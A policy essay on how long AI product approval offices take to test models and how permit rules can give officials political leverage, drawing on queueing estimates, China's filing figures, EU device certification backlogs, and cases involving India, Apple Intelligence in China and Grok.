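Suppose an office has three testing teams, and each takes six weeks on average to test a model. Together they can test 26 models a year. This office is larger than the one budgeted earlier, which had eight technical staff. If its staff also spent 17 to 18 person-weeks testing each model, and the same amount of time building and repairing tests, it would need about 21 technical staff.

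The standard queueing model for such an office makes these assumptions:

- Applications arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- The length of a test also varies at random, with many short tests and a few very long ones.
- The office takes applications in order, and no applicant gives up.
- The teams work all year, and any team can test any model.

Let *λ* be the number of applications a year, and let *a* = 6*λ*/52, which is the average number of teams at work. The chance *C* that a new applicant finds all three teams busy is:

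*C* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*³/6) × 26/(26 − *λ*)

The average wait, in years, is *C*/(26 − *λ*). With 18 applications a year, *C* is 48%, so the wait is 0.48/8 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks. With 24 applications, *C* is 86% and the office can handle only two more models a year, so the wait is 0.86/2 = 0.43 years, or about 22 weeks.

| Applications a year | Capacity used | Applicants who start at once | Average wait before testing | Applicants who wait over a year |
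|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 80% | Under 1 week | Almost none |
| 18 | 69% | 52% | 3 weeks | Almost none |
| 22 | 85% | 28% | 9 weeks | 1% |
| 24 | 92% | 14% | 22 weeks | 12% |
| 25 | 96% | 7% | 48 weeks | 34% |
| 30 | 115% | Eventually none | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

The wait rises so steeply because a team can't use idle weeks to work on applications that haven't arrived yet. A quiet March doesn't help when five applications arrive together in June. With 18 applications a year, the teams usually catch up before the next rush, but with 24 they often don't. At 30, the queue grows by about four models a year, which adds about eight weeks to the wait each year.

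The test takes another six weeks, so the total is about 28 weeks at 24 applications a year. OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on 22 September 2026, and by early December the UK institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A bank that applied in September to use one of the first two models would, on average, get its answer in early April 2027.

These are long-run averages. An office that opened with an empty queue would take years to reach the 22-week figure, so its early waits could look deceptively short. But real applications often come in bunches, which lengthen waits, and Vietnam's deadlines in March and September 2027 could easily produce a bunch.

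The estimated wait also depends on how much test lengths vary. If every test took exactly six weeks, the average wait at 24 applications would fall by about half, to 11 weeks, because no applicant would be stuck behind a very long test. An office can get part of this benefit by limiting how long any one test may run.

Small offices need proportionally more spare capacity than large ones to keep waits short. If the ten-model office worked as a single team and received eight applications a year, a fifth of its capacity would be spare, but applicants would still wait about 21 weeks. The three-team office would be almost as busy with 20 applications a year, but its applicants would wait only about five weeks. This is another reason for neighbouring states to share an office, if they can agree on how to run it.

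### What do China's figures show?

China completed 446 generative AI filings in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and had 988 in total by 30 June 2026 (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

Both figures fit the official notices. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported a total of 1,245 at the end of October. Subtracting the 133 filings it announced for September and October and the 124 that Yicai reported for July and August gives 988 at the end of June. Going back another six months gives 748 at the end of 2025, and subtracting the 446 filings from that year leaves 302. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports the same total from the regulator for December 2024.

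Generative AI filings in China picked up sharply during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 filings in January and February. By the end of October, the year's total had reached 497, more than in all of 2025.

These figures count completed filings and don't measure how long applicants waited. The best-known figure for waiting time comes from Beijing, where one-on-one guidance reportedly cut the average filing time from four months to two. GMT8 Press attributes this figure to a city press conference in February 2026. At another press conference in July, city officials said that four "service stations" had greatly shortened the process by explaining the rules and screening applications early, but they gave no new average (Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026)).

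The two-month average may leave out much of the wait. If it is measured from the day a company submits its file, early screening moves some of the work outside the measured period. Screening probably does save some time, since a complete file needs fewer rounds of questions, but the published average doesn't show how much.

The average may also leave out failed attempts. A guide on the Guangzhou city government's website describes a review and technical tests by the provincial office, followed by another review by the national regulator. A company that fails the provincial stage can correct and resubmit its file, but one that fails the national stage must file again. If the wait is measured afresh for each attempt, a company that waited a year might appear in the average as a two-month case. The guide sets no deadline for either authority, and Sabio warns foreign companies that full filing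 can take several months.

Foreign companies may well wait longer than the average. Beijing's first approved model from a foreign-invested company, an assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars, completed filing in November 2025, more than two years after the rules took effect (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025)). That may be because Mercedes applied late.

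In a steady queue, the average number of cases under review equals the completion rate times the average time each case takes (Little's law). China completed about 66 filings a month in September and October. If reviews nationwide took two months, as in Beijing, roughly 133 services would be under review at any time, and twice as many if they took four. An office with three teams and a six-week test could have only three services under review at a time.

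### Europe ran short of certifiers too

A long backlog built up after the European Union tightened its rules for medical devices, even though it is rich and already had certifiers. Since May 2021, a regulation has required most devices above the lowest risk class to have a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, shows that the gap between applications received and certificates issued grew every year, from 3,774 at the end of 2021 to 12,025 at the end of 2025. By then, members had received 25,978 applications and issued 13,953 certificates. A little of the growth may come from new members joining.

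At the 2025 rate of 4,270 certificates a year, a backlog of 12,025 applicants would take 2.8 years to clear even if nobody else applied. But some of those applicants have withdrawn or been refused, so the true queue is shorter.

In a European Commission survey published in August 2025, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months on average, after signing the contract, to issue certificates for both a manufacturer's quality management system and its product. Another 29% took 19 to 24 months, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Reaching a signed contract could add two months or more.

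Manufacturers caused much of the delay. On average, they had the file for 58% of the time, so in a 16-month case the notified body would have had it for about seven months. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports only 650 refusals among 28,489 applications, most commonly because the file was incomplete. An AI office could prevent many incomplete applications by publishing a model application that shows exactly what evidence it requires.

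In 2025, the notified bodies cut the number of employees who assess devices by 8% and subcontractors by 21%, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. They were receiving fewer new applications, and their income comes largely from manufacturers' fees. Team-NB warned that training a new employee takes 12 to 18 months, so the bodies couldn't quickly rebuild their staff if applications rose again. A government that funds AI testers only from application fees could face the same problem.

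In 2023 the EU let many devices certified under its old rules stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, so patients could still get them while the devices waited for new certificates. A state approving AI products for the first time can't do the same because it has no earlier certificates to extend.

### When does an update need a new test?

Most AI products change several times a year, so reassessments can create more work than new applications do, depending on how the law defines a "significant change". For example, a bank that adds a source of income data to its high-risk credit system might need a new assessment under VCI Legal's broad reading of Vietnam's decree, but might not under Tilleke & Gibbins' narrower reading.

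Suppose the three teams receive ten new applications a year, which take up 60 of their 156 team-weeks. Each approved product gets six updates a year, one of which replaces the underlying model. The table compares four possible rules.

| What happens after an update | Team-weeks needed with 10 approved products | With 20 approved products |
|---|---|---|
| Every update gets a full six-week test | 420 | 780 |
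| Only a new underlying model gets a full test | 120 | 180 |
| Every update gets a one-week rerun, and one in 20 then needs a full test | 138 | 216 |
| The developer tests updates, and officials spend a week checking one in ten | 66 | 72 |

Testing every update in full is impossible. The next two rules are manageable with ten products but not with 20, even with the same number of new applications, because the amount of reassessment depends on how many products are in use. An office could therefore keep up in its first year, fall behind in its third and be wrongly blamed for becoming less efficient.

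Testing only new models would miss a bank that weakened the filter around its assistant. Only the last rule keeps the testing workload low as approvals accumulate, but it depends on developers reporting honestly, which is hard to enforce in a small market. Officials could combine the two by testing each new model fully and spot-checking everything else. With 20 products, that would take 190 team-weeks, so they would still have to limit the full tests to the most dangerous products.

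China seems to apply its rules on changes unevenly. In July 2026 it announced the filing of Apple Intelligence for phones, and in November Apple completed another filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one registry entry, though they differ much more than the same service running on a phone and a tablet.

A regulator must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Of the 201 models that Beijing had filed by January 2026, 109 were fine-tuned (further trained) versions of models already in the registry (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026)). If a lighter review of these versions took half as long as a full one, the city would save more than a quarter of its review time. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the lighter review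 should at least repeat the safety tests.

Renewals also add to the load. EU device certificates last at most five years, and the first are now coming up for renewal while manufacturers are still applying for new ones. MedDeviceGuide's *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026 2027 Guide* cites an industry association's warning of "a new major bottleneck". Five years is far too long for a chatbot's approval to last, but annual renewal would require the three-team office to fully retest every product in use each year.

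### Ways to shorten the wait

The best remedies for a small office reduce the amount of testing it has to do. The examples below start from 24 applications a year, six-week tests and an average wait of 22 weeks.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the least risky quarter of applications | Wait falls to 3 weeks | An official check on the exempt products |
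| Test each model once, then each product briefly | Work falls from 144 team-weeks to 80 | Some chance of finding faults specific to one product |
| Charge fees and hire a fourth team | Wait falls to 2 weeks | Access for small firms that can't afford the fee |
| Cut the average test from six weeks to five | Wait falls to 4 weeks | Some depth in every test |
| Set a legal deadline | None by itself | Depth, if officials hurry to meet it |
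| Approve automatically after the deadline | Sets a maximum wait | The test itself, for products that reach the deadline |

An exemption works only if officials can recognise the low-risk products. If they exempt the wrong ones, or if companies can describe a dangerous product as harmless, the queue will be shorter but users will be less safe. Vietnam has exempted far more than a quarter, requiring outside certificates for only six of its 46 listed kinds of system.

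Testing each model only once saves more work when more products share a model. The table assumes that 24 products run on eight models, with four weeks of work on each model and two on each product. If every product had its own model, no work would be saved. A mistake in the shared test would also affect every product that relied on it, so the strongest team should do that test.

China already uses a version of this remedy, and its lighter route, registration, is growing faster. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration, compared with 133 model filings. Beijing's officials plan to go further and let the service stations register some products themselves, with spot checks by the city. But each station's annual assessment would include the number of registrations as well as product quality. This would give stations a reason to accept doubtful products, so the city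 would have to make spot checks often enough to stop them.

A fourth team would need about seven technical staff. At the salaries and overheads assumed earlier, this would cost roughly $756,000 a year, or $32,000 per application. A frontier developer would hardly notice a fee that size, but a local startup might. The government could charge smaller companies less, though it would then have to find the rest of the money elsewhere. It should also hire before the queue forms, since new staff may need a year or more to become useful.

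Applicants like legal deadlines because they make waits more predictable. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed maximum times for notified bodies, with "clock-stops" that pause the count in defined circumstances. IPN's *EU draft rules on Annex VII* reports that Team-NB supports the aim but fears unintended effects on quality, capacity and cost. Team-NB's members would bear the burden of the deadlines, but their concern about quality is supported by a simple calculation. With 30 applications a year, three teams could reduce the average wait to three weeks only by cutting the average test to less than four weeks.

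Some kind of clock-stop is fair, since an authority can't test a product whose developer won't answer questions. But it also makes it easy for officials to meet the deadline on paper by sending a minor question on the last day. Publishing both the total time from application to decision and the time on the official clock would make this visible.

Automatic approval gives developers the most certainty but protects users the least. If 30 applications arrive in a year and the teams can test 26, at least four products would be approved untested. If, as assumed earlier, 10% of the products are unsafe and a real test catches 80% of those while wrongly failing 10% of safe ones, the four automatic approvals would make up about 16% of all approvals but 43% of the unsafe ones.

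The share could be even higher, because a developer with a weak product would have a reason to submit a long, confusing file so that the deadline passes before the office finishes its review. A safer version would approve a product only provisionally, perhaps for a limited number of customers and with a person confirming each decision. Automatic refusal would prevent the untested launches, but it would penalize applicants for the office's staff shortage.

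### What do people use while they wait?

Some people will wait, and others will keep using an older version or switch to an unapproved product. Bank staff, for example, may paste customers' questions into a foreign chatbot on their own phones. The bank then loses control of the data, and the regulator has no record if something goes wrong.

States can block some of these alternatives, because apps depend on stores and servers that officials can identify. In July 2023, shortly before China's generative AI rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, telling their developers that they lacked the necessary licence (the law firm Han Kun, 2023). In July 2026, Beijing's officials reported taking down 57 apps in the first phase of that year's campaign against AI abuses.

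An open-weight model is much harder to stop. Once someone has downloaded it, they can run it without an app store or an account with the developer. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, and a company can run larger ones on rented machines abroad. The developer of a hosted service can at least watch for misuse and correct faults, but no one can be sure of updating every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

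Relying on foreign tests may not help much with Chinese open-weight models. According to an August 2026 headline in a weekly digest from a Chinese industrial cybersecurity centre, the White House said that these models didn't need to undergo US safety tests. A regulator in Nairobi waiting for American results on one of them could wait indefinitely.

Delay can therefore expose users to more danger than the product in the queue would have. Let *u* be the share of waiting products that are unsafe, *v* the unsafe share of the substitutes, and *x* the share of would-be users who switch to a substitute while the rest use nothing. During the wait, delay reduces people's exposure to unsafe products only if:

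*x* × *v* < *u*

Suppose 10% of the waiting products are unsafe, compared with 25% of the substitutes. Delay then protects people only if fewer than 40% of them switch to a substitute. These figures are invented, and the true ones will differ between sectors. Surgeons can't easily replace a robot with something they downloaded, so almost none would switch. That makes a long test easier to justify for surgical robots than for essay-writing tools, which students can replace in minutes.

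The approval rule still has some force where open-weight models are available. A bank or hospital that uses an unapproved one to serve customers could lose its licence, and inspectors can ask which model it is running. Regulators mostly can't reach private users and criminals, so a state shouldn't rely on approval to keep them from using a dangerous open-weight model.

The office could test models that many people already use without waiting for an application, and publish the results. Testing the four most popular ones would take 24 team-weeks a year. Local firms would learn which models had serious faults before building on them. But these tests would join the same queue as applications. At an office with 18 applications a year, four extra tests would raise the average wait from three weeks to about nine.

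## Does approval without testing become political leverage?

It can. If approval doesn't depend on a test result, an official who can delay a launch can ask for something in return for approving it, such as a bribe, an investment or a change in what a chatbot tells people about the government. Research on ordinary permits suggests that this is common. The AI cases are less clear. India dropped its permission rule after two weeks, and the claim that China delayed Apple's AI features because of a trade dispute rests on unnamed sources.

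### How a missing test gives officials something to sell

Under an approval rule, officials can hurt an applicant by doing nothing. Suppose a developer expects to earn $12 million a year in a country from a model that a newer one will soon replace, so each month of delay costs it about $1 million. If officials can delay a decision for six months without breaking any rule, the developer is better off meeting any demand that costs less than $6 million. Officials don't need to make an explicit threat, because the developer can calculate the cost of delay itself.

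A repeatable test reduces officials' leverage. If the pass mark is 90% and the product answers 95% of the questions safely, officials need another reason to refuse it, and a judge or journalist can ask what that reason is. If the law requires only that the product be "reliable", they can refuse almost any product, since every language model makes mistakes.

Officials can also sell leniency. The developer of a bad product may offer money or jobs in exchange for approval. This is harder to discover than an unfair delay, because neither side has any reason to complain and the people who later use the product don't know about the deal.

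Testing doesn't remove all of this leverage, because someone still chooses the questions, the pass mark and the order of the queue. A state can also avoid the problem without testing if it accepts every application automatically, as Vietnam's AI portal is meant to do for notices. Approval becomes dangerous when officials can actually refuse applications and no evidence limits how they use that power.

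Some demands are legitimate policy even if developers dislike the cost, such as a health ministry requiring every applicant to submit test results in the national language. A fair way to judge a demand is to ask whether officials would be willing to publish it and apply it to everyone.

The problem gets worse when several authorities must each agree, as *Corruption* (1993), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, argues. In an invented example, 100 firms want a permit, and the most each would pay in bribes is spread evenly between nothing and $100,000. A single corrupt official does best by asking for $50,000, which 50 firms pay. If firms need permits from two officials who set their prices independently, each official asks for about $33,000. The total rises to about $67,000, and only 33 firms pay. Together the officials also collect less than the single official would, because each ignores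 the bribes the other loses when a higher price drives firms away. A state that divides AI approval between a central authority, a sector regulator and a province should therefore make one of them responsible for the final decision.

### India demanded permission for two weeks

In February 2024 a user of the social network X asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. According to the technology site MySmartPrice, Gemini cited unidentified sources and replied that some of his policies had been called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, publicly condemned the answer.

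On 1 March India's IT ministry issued an advisory requiring online platforms to get explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, show users a consent pop-up and embed metadata in AI-generated content so that officials could trace it. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes the advisory as part of growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national elections.

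The ministry didn't say how much testing was enough. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* lists "untested" among several terms that have no uniform definition. A developer couldn't show that its model fell outside the rule, and an official had no standard for deciding which models to permit.

On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms would need permission and that startups were exempt. The exemption probably reassured many small firms, though they had to learn the order's scope from a minister's social media account. It also left the rule aimed mainly at companies like Google. Founders kept criticising the rule. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the legal blog IPRMENTLAW.

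The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement and the status reports that platforms were supposed to submit. As IAPP explains, it kept the labels for unreliable models and told platforms to prevent people from using AI to produce unlawful content.

The order of events suggests that the government introduced a permission rule because a chatbot had embarrassed it. *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm JSA, connects the advisory to the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi. But it also says that the ministry was building on a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes, so officials were already worried about AI content before that dispute.

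It is just as hard to say whether the pressure worked. On 12 March Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India. It had announced similar limits in December 2023, before the dispute, so the restriction may not have been a concession.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) presents the withdrawal as a sign that the government can adapt quickly. That is a reasonable reading, and dropping a bad rule in 14 days is certainly better than defending it for years. For developers, though, the same speed is a risk, because a ministry that can create a permission rule in a week can do it again. The rule didn't last long enough to show whether officials would have traded permission for anything. If India's 2026 plans lead to compulsory tests, the government could avoid repeating the mistake by specifying the tests before requiring them.

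### Did Beijing hold back Apple's AI?

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. In early December 2026, ordinary iPhone users in China still did not have it. The reason for the delay is not well documented.

Part of the explanation is Chinese policy towards all foreign models. In November 2024 the Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior official at China's internet regulator. According to 9to5Mac, the official said that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local groups, while working through a Chinese partner would be "simple and straightforward". This is arguably the clearest use of approval as leverage in the case, since it pushes foreign firms towards Chinese suppliers. The official was quite open about the condition, which seems to apply to every foreign company.

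Apple found a partner in Alibaba, whose chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that the company would supply AI technology for iPhones sold in China.

The trade-war claim comes from a June 2025 Financial Times report, summarized most fully in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the companies' applications had stalled at the regulator because of growing uncertainty between China and the United States. One source said that deals involving US companies were taking longer to review, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, would make the final decision and was also involved in the trade talks. Apple, Alibaba, the regulator and the State Council didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

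Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage* treats China's motive as known, but the Financial Times paragraphs it quotes don't say that Beijing asked for anything in return. iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China* is more careful and says it was unclear whether China was using the approval as a bargaining chip or just scrutinizing US companies more closely.

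In September 2025 Bloomberg expected Apple Intelligence to launch in China by the end of that year, according to AppleInsider's *China may get censored Apple Intelligence by end of 2025*. The regulator didn't list Apple's service until 15 July 2026, and Apple still needed further clearance before it could offer the features to consumers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

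The industry ministry then published updated licence records for an iPhone, which list the filing numbers of three AI models, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. The next day, 15 October, Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said that China had approved Apple Intelligence (China Daily, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, 2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
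| October 2024 | Apple launches the features in the United States | Public record |
| November 2024 | A Chinese official recommends local partners | Unnamed official |
| February 2025 | Alibaba confirms the partnership | Statement by its chairman |
| June 2025 | Applications stall because of trade tension | Two unnamed sources |
| 15 July 2026 | The internet regulator lists Apple's phone service | Official list |
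| October 2026 | The industry ministry's licence records show the models | Official records |
| 4 November 2026 | Developers get a test version | Public record |
| 9 November 2026 | The filing extends to tablets and laptops | Official announcement |
| December 2026 | Public release | Planned |

The first version will be limited. Developers could try translation, writing tools and photo editing, but not the new AI version of Siri, Apple's assistant, according to ifeng's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Other devices were cleared a few days later, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Apple released a third test version on 1 December and still planned the public release for that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

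Several facts fit an ordinary slow review about as well as they fit a trade dispute. In the July list, the regulator cleared AI services made specifically for smartphones for the first time, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The list included Apple, Samsung and five Chinese phone makers, so Apple's Chinese rivals got this particular clearance on the same day. Mercedes-Benz, a German company, also didn't complete its filing until late 2025. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, and reviewing that model would probably take longer than reviewing a phone that simply used Alibaba's.

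Huawei and other Chinese firms had sold phones with AI features for years while Apple waited, so the delay hurt Apple's sales. Apple's share of China's high-end phone market fell from 70% in early 2023 to 47%, while Huawei's rose from 13% to 35%, according to Financial Times figures cited by iDrop News. Huawei had other advantages at the time, so the missing AI features explain only part of Apple's decline.

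Apple's filing number includes the digits 20250616, which may be the date the regulator registered the file. If so, officials began processing it less than two weeks after the Financial Times report and took another 13 months to list the service, compared with Beijing's reported average of two to four months. This reading is a guess, and even if correct, it would not explain why the review was slow.

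No public record shows what Beijing asked for or what Washington gave up just before the approval, so the best evidence of a bargain is unavailable. Trade tension may well have slowed the review, but there is no proof that China traded the approval for anything. The case does show that an applicant can't tell a delay caused by trade tension from one meant to win a concession. If the State Council makes the final decision, the body that negotiates over tariffs can also block a product, and Apple would have to take that into account even if nobody mentioned it.

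Apple will still depend on officials after the launch, because the government must also approve updates to the models, according to ChinaTechNews. In 2024, lawyers told Bit Wise that officials seemed to stay in regular contact with developers of other Chinese AI services after a model went online.

### Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without an approval rule

A government doesn't need an approval rule to put pressure on an AI company. In January 2026, people on X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

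Malaysia's communications regulator had first sent X and xAI two notices asking for effective safeguards. It found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. X later restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

The two blocks lasted 12 and 22 days. They probably added to the pressure on X, but British and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same week, so it isn't clear how much Indonesia and Malaysia achieved by themselves.

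The block was also leverage, but it left much less room for abuse. Anyone could see the images, the demand concerned the harm, and the companies knew roughly what would end the block. Officials also had to act in public, whereas under an approval rule they could have kept Grok out by not answering an application. The disadvantage is that people had already been hurt. An approval rule would have prevented this only if officials had thought to test the image tool for it.

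Blocking an AI service can be as political as requiring a permit for it. The Global Network Initiative lists Russia, Turkey and China among the states that block some AI services entirely, for reasons that include control over information. Governments can also apply pressure without a formal decision. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* classes "jaw-boning", or informal pressure by officials, among measures that are often less transparent than laws. As an example, it reports that Chinese officials pushed local companies to buy Chinese AI chips. A state that repealed its approval rule could still use blocking and informal pressure.

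### What happens with other permits?

Economists were studying permits long before anyone approved AI. In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) counted the official steps required in each of 85 countries before a new firm could operate legally. The number ranged from two in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. On average, the process took 47 working days and cost 47% of annual income per person, excluding bribes.

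The researchers found that countries requiring more steps did not have better products or less pollution, which suggests that the steps did not protect the public. Countries with heavier entry rules also had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, even after the researchers accounted for income. They concluded that the rules mostly served politicians and officials.

This is a comparison between countries, so it can't show that permits cause corruption. A corrupt government may create more permits, or weak courts may lead to both. The rules also covered ordinary businesses, many of them harmless, while AI approval is supposed to pick out dangerous products. Delays in registering a business therefore don't show that safety tests are useless.

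The evidence from Delhi is closer to the question, because a driving licence has a real safety purpose. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007) followed 822 people who wanted a licence and randomly divided them into three groups. They offered one group a 2,000-rupee bonus for obtaining a licence within 32 days, gave another free driving lessons, and gave the third nothing. Afterwards the researchers gave the participants a surprise driving test of their own.

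People with the bonus were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a licence than those who got nothing, and also more likely to get one without being able to drive. Across the study, about 71% of those who obtained a licence never took the official test, and 62% failed the researchers' test. Licence recipients typically paid more than twice the official fee, and the extra money went through agents who dealt with the officials.

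The officials seemed to fail good and bad drivers more or less at random on their own driving test, which gave even good drivers a reason to hire an agent. An AI authority that relied on a vague paper review could create the same incentive. If a careful developer is as likely to be refused as a careless one, both may decide that a well-connected consultant is a better investment than more safety work.

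The Delhi study also shows that a legally required test works only if officials give it and someone else can check the result. Researchers exposed the problem there with an independent test that took a few minutes per driver. A spot check of an AI product would cost more but could serve the same purpose.

A later study in Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers had reformed the pollution audits, is a good reason to be careful about removing officials' discretion entirely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they roughly doubled the number of inspections and assigned the extra visits at random, so that officials couldn't choose the targets.

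The extra inspections barely improved compliance. The random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the regulator's own visits. Officials had been inspecting half the plants less than once a year and those they thought dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

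The two Indian results are compatible because the officials had discretion over different things. Inspectors in Gujarat chose which factories to visit but then had to measure the chimney emissions, while officials in Delhi could decide the result itself. An AI authority could let experienced staff choose which products to inspect but require them to base the verdict on a published measure. It should still inspect some products at random, because a new office won't know its developers as well as Gujarat's inspectors knew their factories, and because a corrupt official could choose never to inspect a friend's product.

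### Who has the stronger hand?

Apple waited two years because China is one of its largest markets. Most middle-income states can't expect developers to wait that long. A developer that expects to earn $400,000 a year in a country might spend $50,000 on extra tests in the local language, but it won't build a data centre there to speed up an approval. It will launch elsewhere first, and perhaps never launch in that country.

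The developer also has to think about precedent. Suppose one small state asks it to change how its chatbot describes a border dispute, and the change would cost $100,000. If agreeing leads nine other governments to ask for changes that cost as much, the total would be $1 million. A global company may therefore refuse a small market a change that it could easily afford.

| Applicant | Alternative to waiting | Stronger side |
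|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer in a small market | Skip the country | Developer |
| Foreign developer in a very large market | Give up a lot of money | State |
| Foreign firm with local factories or shops | Leave, at a high cost | Usually the state |
| Local startup | Close or move abroad | State |
| Local bank or hospital | Do without the product | State |

As with fines for false reports, a small state will have little leverage over a company like OpenAI or Google. It will have much more over its own startups and banks, the firms that most AI strategies are supposed to help.

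The government also has something to lose if a popular model leaves, because local firms have to rebuild their products and voters may blame the minister. Indonesia faced this kind of pressure in 2022, when it blocked PayPal for not registering. People complained that they couldn't reach their money, so the ministry reopened the service for a few days to let them withdraw it. PayPal then registered, probably because the demand was easy to meet as well as because Indonesia is a large market.

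But an official who delays an application may bear none of these costs. An official who wants a bribe doesn't lose money when a hospital has to wait for a better diagnostic tool, so a state's weak position abroad doesn't protect local applicants from its officials.

### How could outsiders spot abuse?

Suppose an authority decides ten similar applications in a year, and the three from one country take the longest. If the order were random, the chance of this would be about 0.8%, so the result would be a good reason to ask questions. If only one application came from that country, it would have a 10% chance of being the slowest, so we can't conclude much from a single case like Apple's.

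Even a very unlikely pattern doesn't prove a bad motive. The three developers may all have sent incomplete files, and anyone who compares enough groups of applicants will find an unlikely pattern somewhere.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants wait very different times | Some files were incomplete | Days with the authority and days with the applicant |
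| Approval comes just after an unrelated investment or trade deal | Coincidence | Dated test results and drafts of the decision |
| Officials ask for something outside the criteria | They have discovered a new risk | The written request and its legal basis |
| A rule changes after a dispute with one company | The dispute revealed a real gap | Evidence about other companies' products |
| One consultant's clients get through faster | The consultant prepares better files | Results of independent retests, by consultant |

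The absence of approvals for a whole group is another weak sign. GZERO Media's *Why Apple's having a rotten time in China* reports that China had approved 117 generative AI products by March 2024, none from a foreign developer. Officials could have been turning foreign developers away, but it could equally be that few had applied. Outsiders can't tell which without the number of applications, and China publishes only the approvals.

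Frequent rule changes make comparison even harder. According to accounts reported by Bit Wise in 2024, China's process could differ between companies and from quarter to quarter. An unusual wait in such a system may result from confusion, but that confusion also makes it easier to hide a favour.

### Which safeguards would work?

Published criteria do the most to reduce political leverage, provided that someone can measure whether a system meets them. One such criterion is a limit on how often a loan assistant may misstate interest rates. A state that can't test systems could instead publish a list of required documents and approve every complete application. That would remove most of the leverage, but approval would then serve little purpose.

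Approval criteria can be abusive even when officials apply them consistently. For example, a law might openly require a chatbot to praise the government. Publishing the criteria at least lets voters and foreign governments see that requirement and argue about it.

Written reasons take little time to produce. If each decision took a lawyer two days to write up, an office with ten applications a year would spend 20 days on them. The reasons should say which criterion the product failed, what evidence showed this and what the developer could change. An official can still copy a standard paragraph into every refusal, so the authority should attach the test results, leaving out only the secret test questions. It should publish reasons for approvals too, because an approval given as a favour, unlike a refusal, draws no complaints.

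A deadline limits how long officials can use delay as a threat, although they can pause it or refuse on the last day. It works best when officials must also give written reasons for a refusal, because refusing openly and explaining why is riskier for an official than not replying.

Appeal is the weakest of the four when the state has no testers. Judges can check whether officials followed the published procedure and treated similar applicants alike, but neither they nor anyone they could easily consult can tell whether a model is safe. A ruling that takes 18 months is useless if the developer has already replaced the model. Many applicants won't appeal at all, because the same office will decide on their next product.

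A faster appeal could send the product to a second laboratory, perhaps abroad, to rerun the disputed test under the same rules. The law could also let industry associations and consumer groups challenge decisions. An association can complain on behalf of a member that is afraid to, without naming it, and a patients' group could object to an approval that both the official and the developer are happy with.

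States should also keep approval away from the people who negotiate investment and trade. The staff who decide on a product shouldn't attend those negotiations, and if a minister wants to intervene, the law could require a written instruction that becomes public within, say, 90 days. Governments will want an exception for national security, and they sometimes need one because a public explanation could reveal a weakness to attackers. But an unlimited exception would let officials relabel almost any favour or grudge as a security matter, so a judge or a parliamentary committee should see the evidence, and the instruction should lapse unless renewed.
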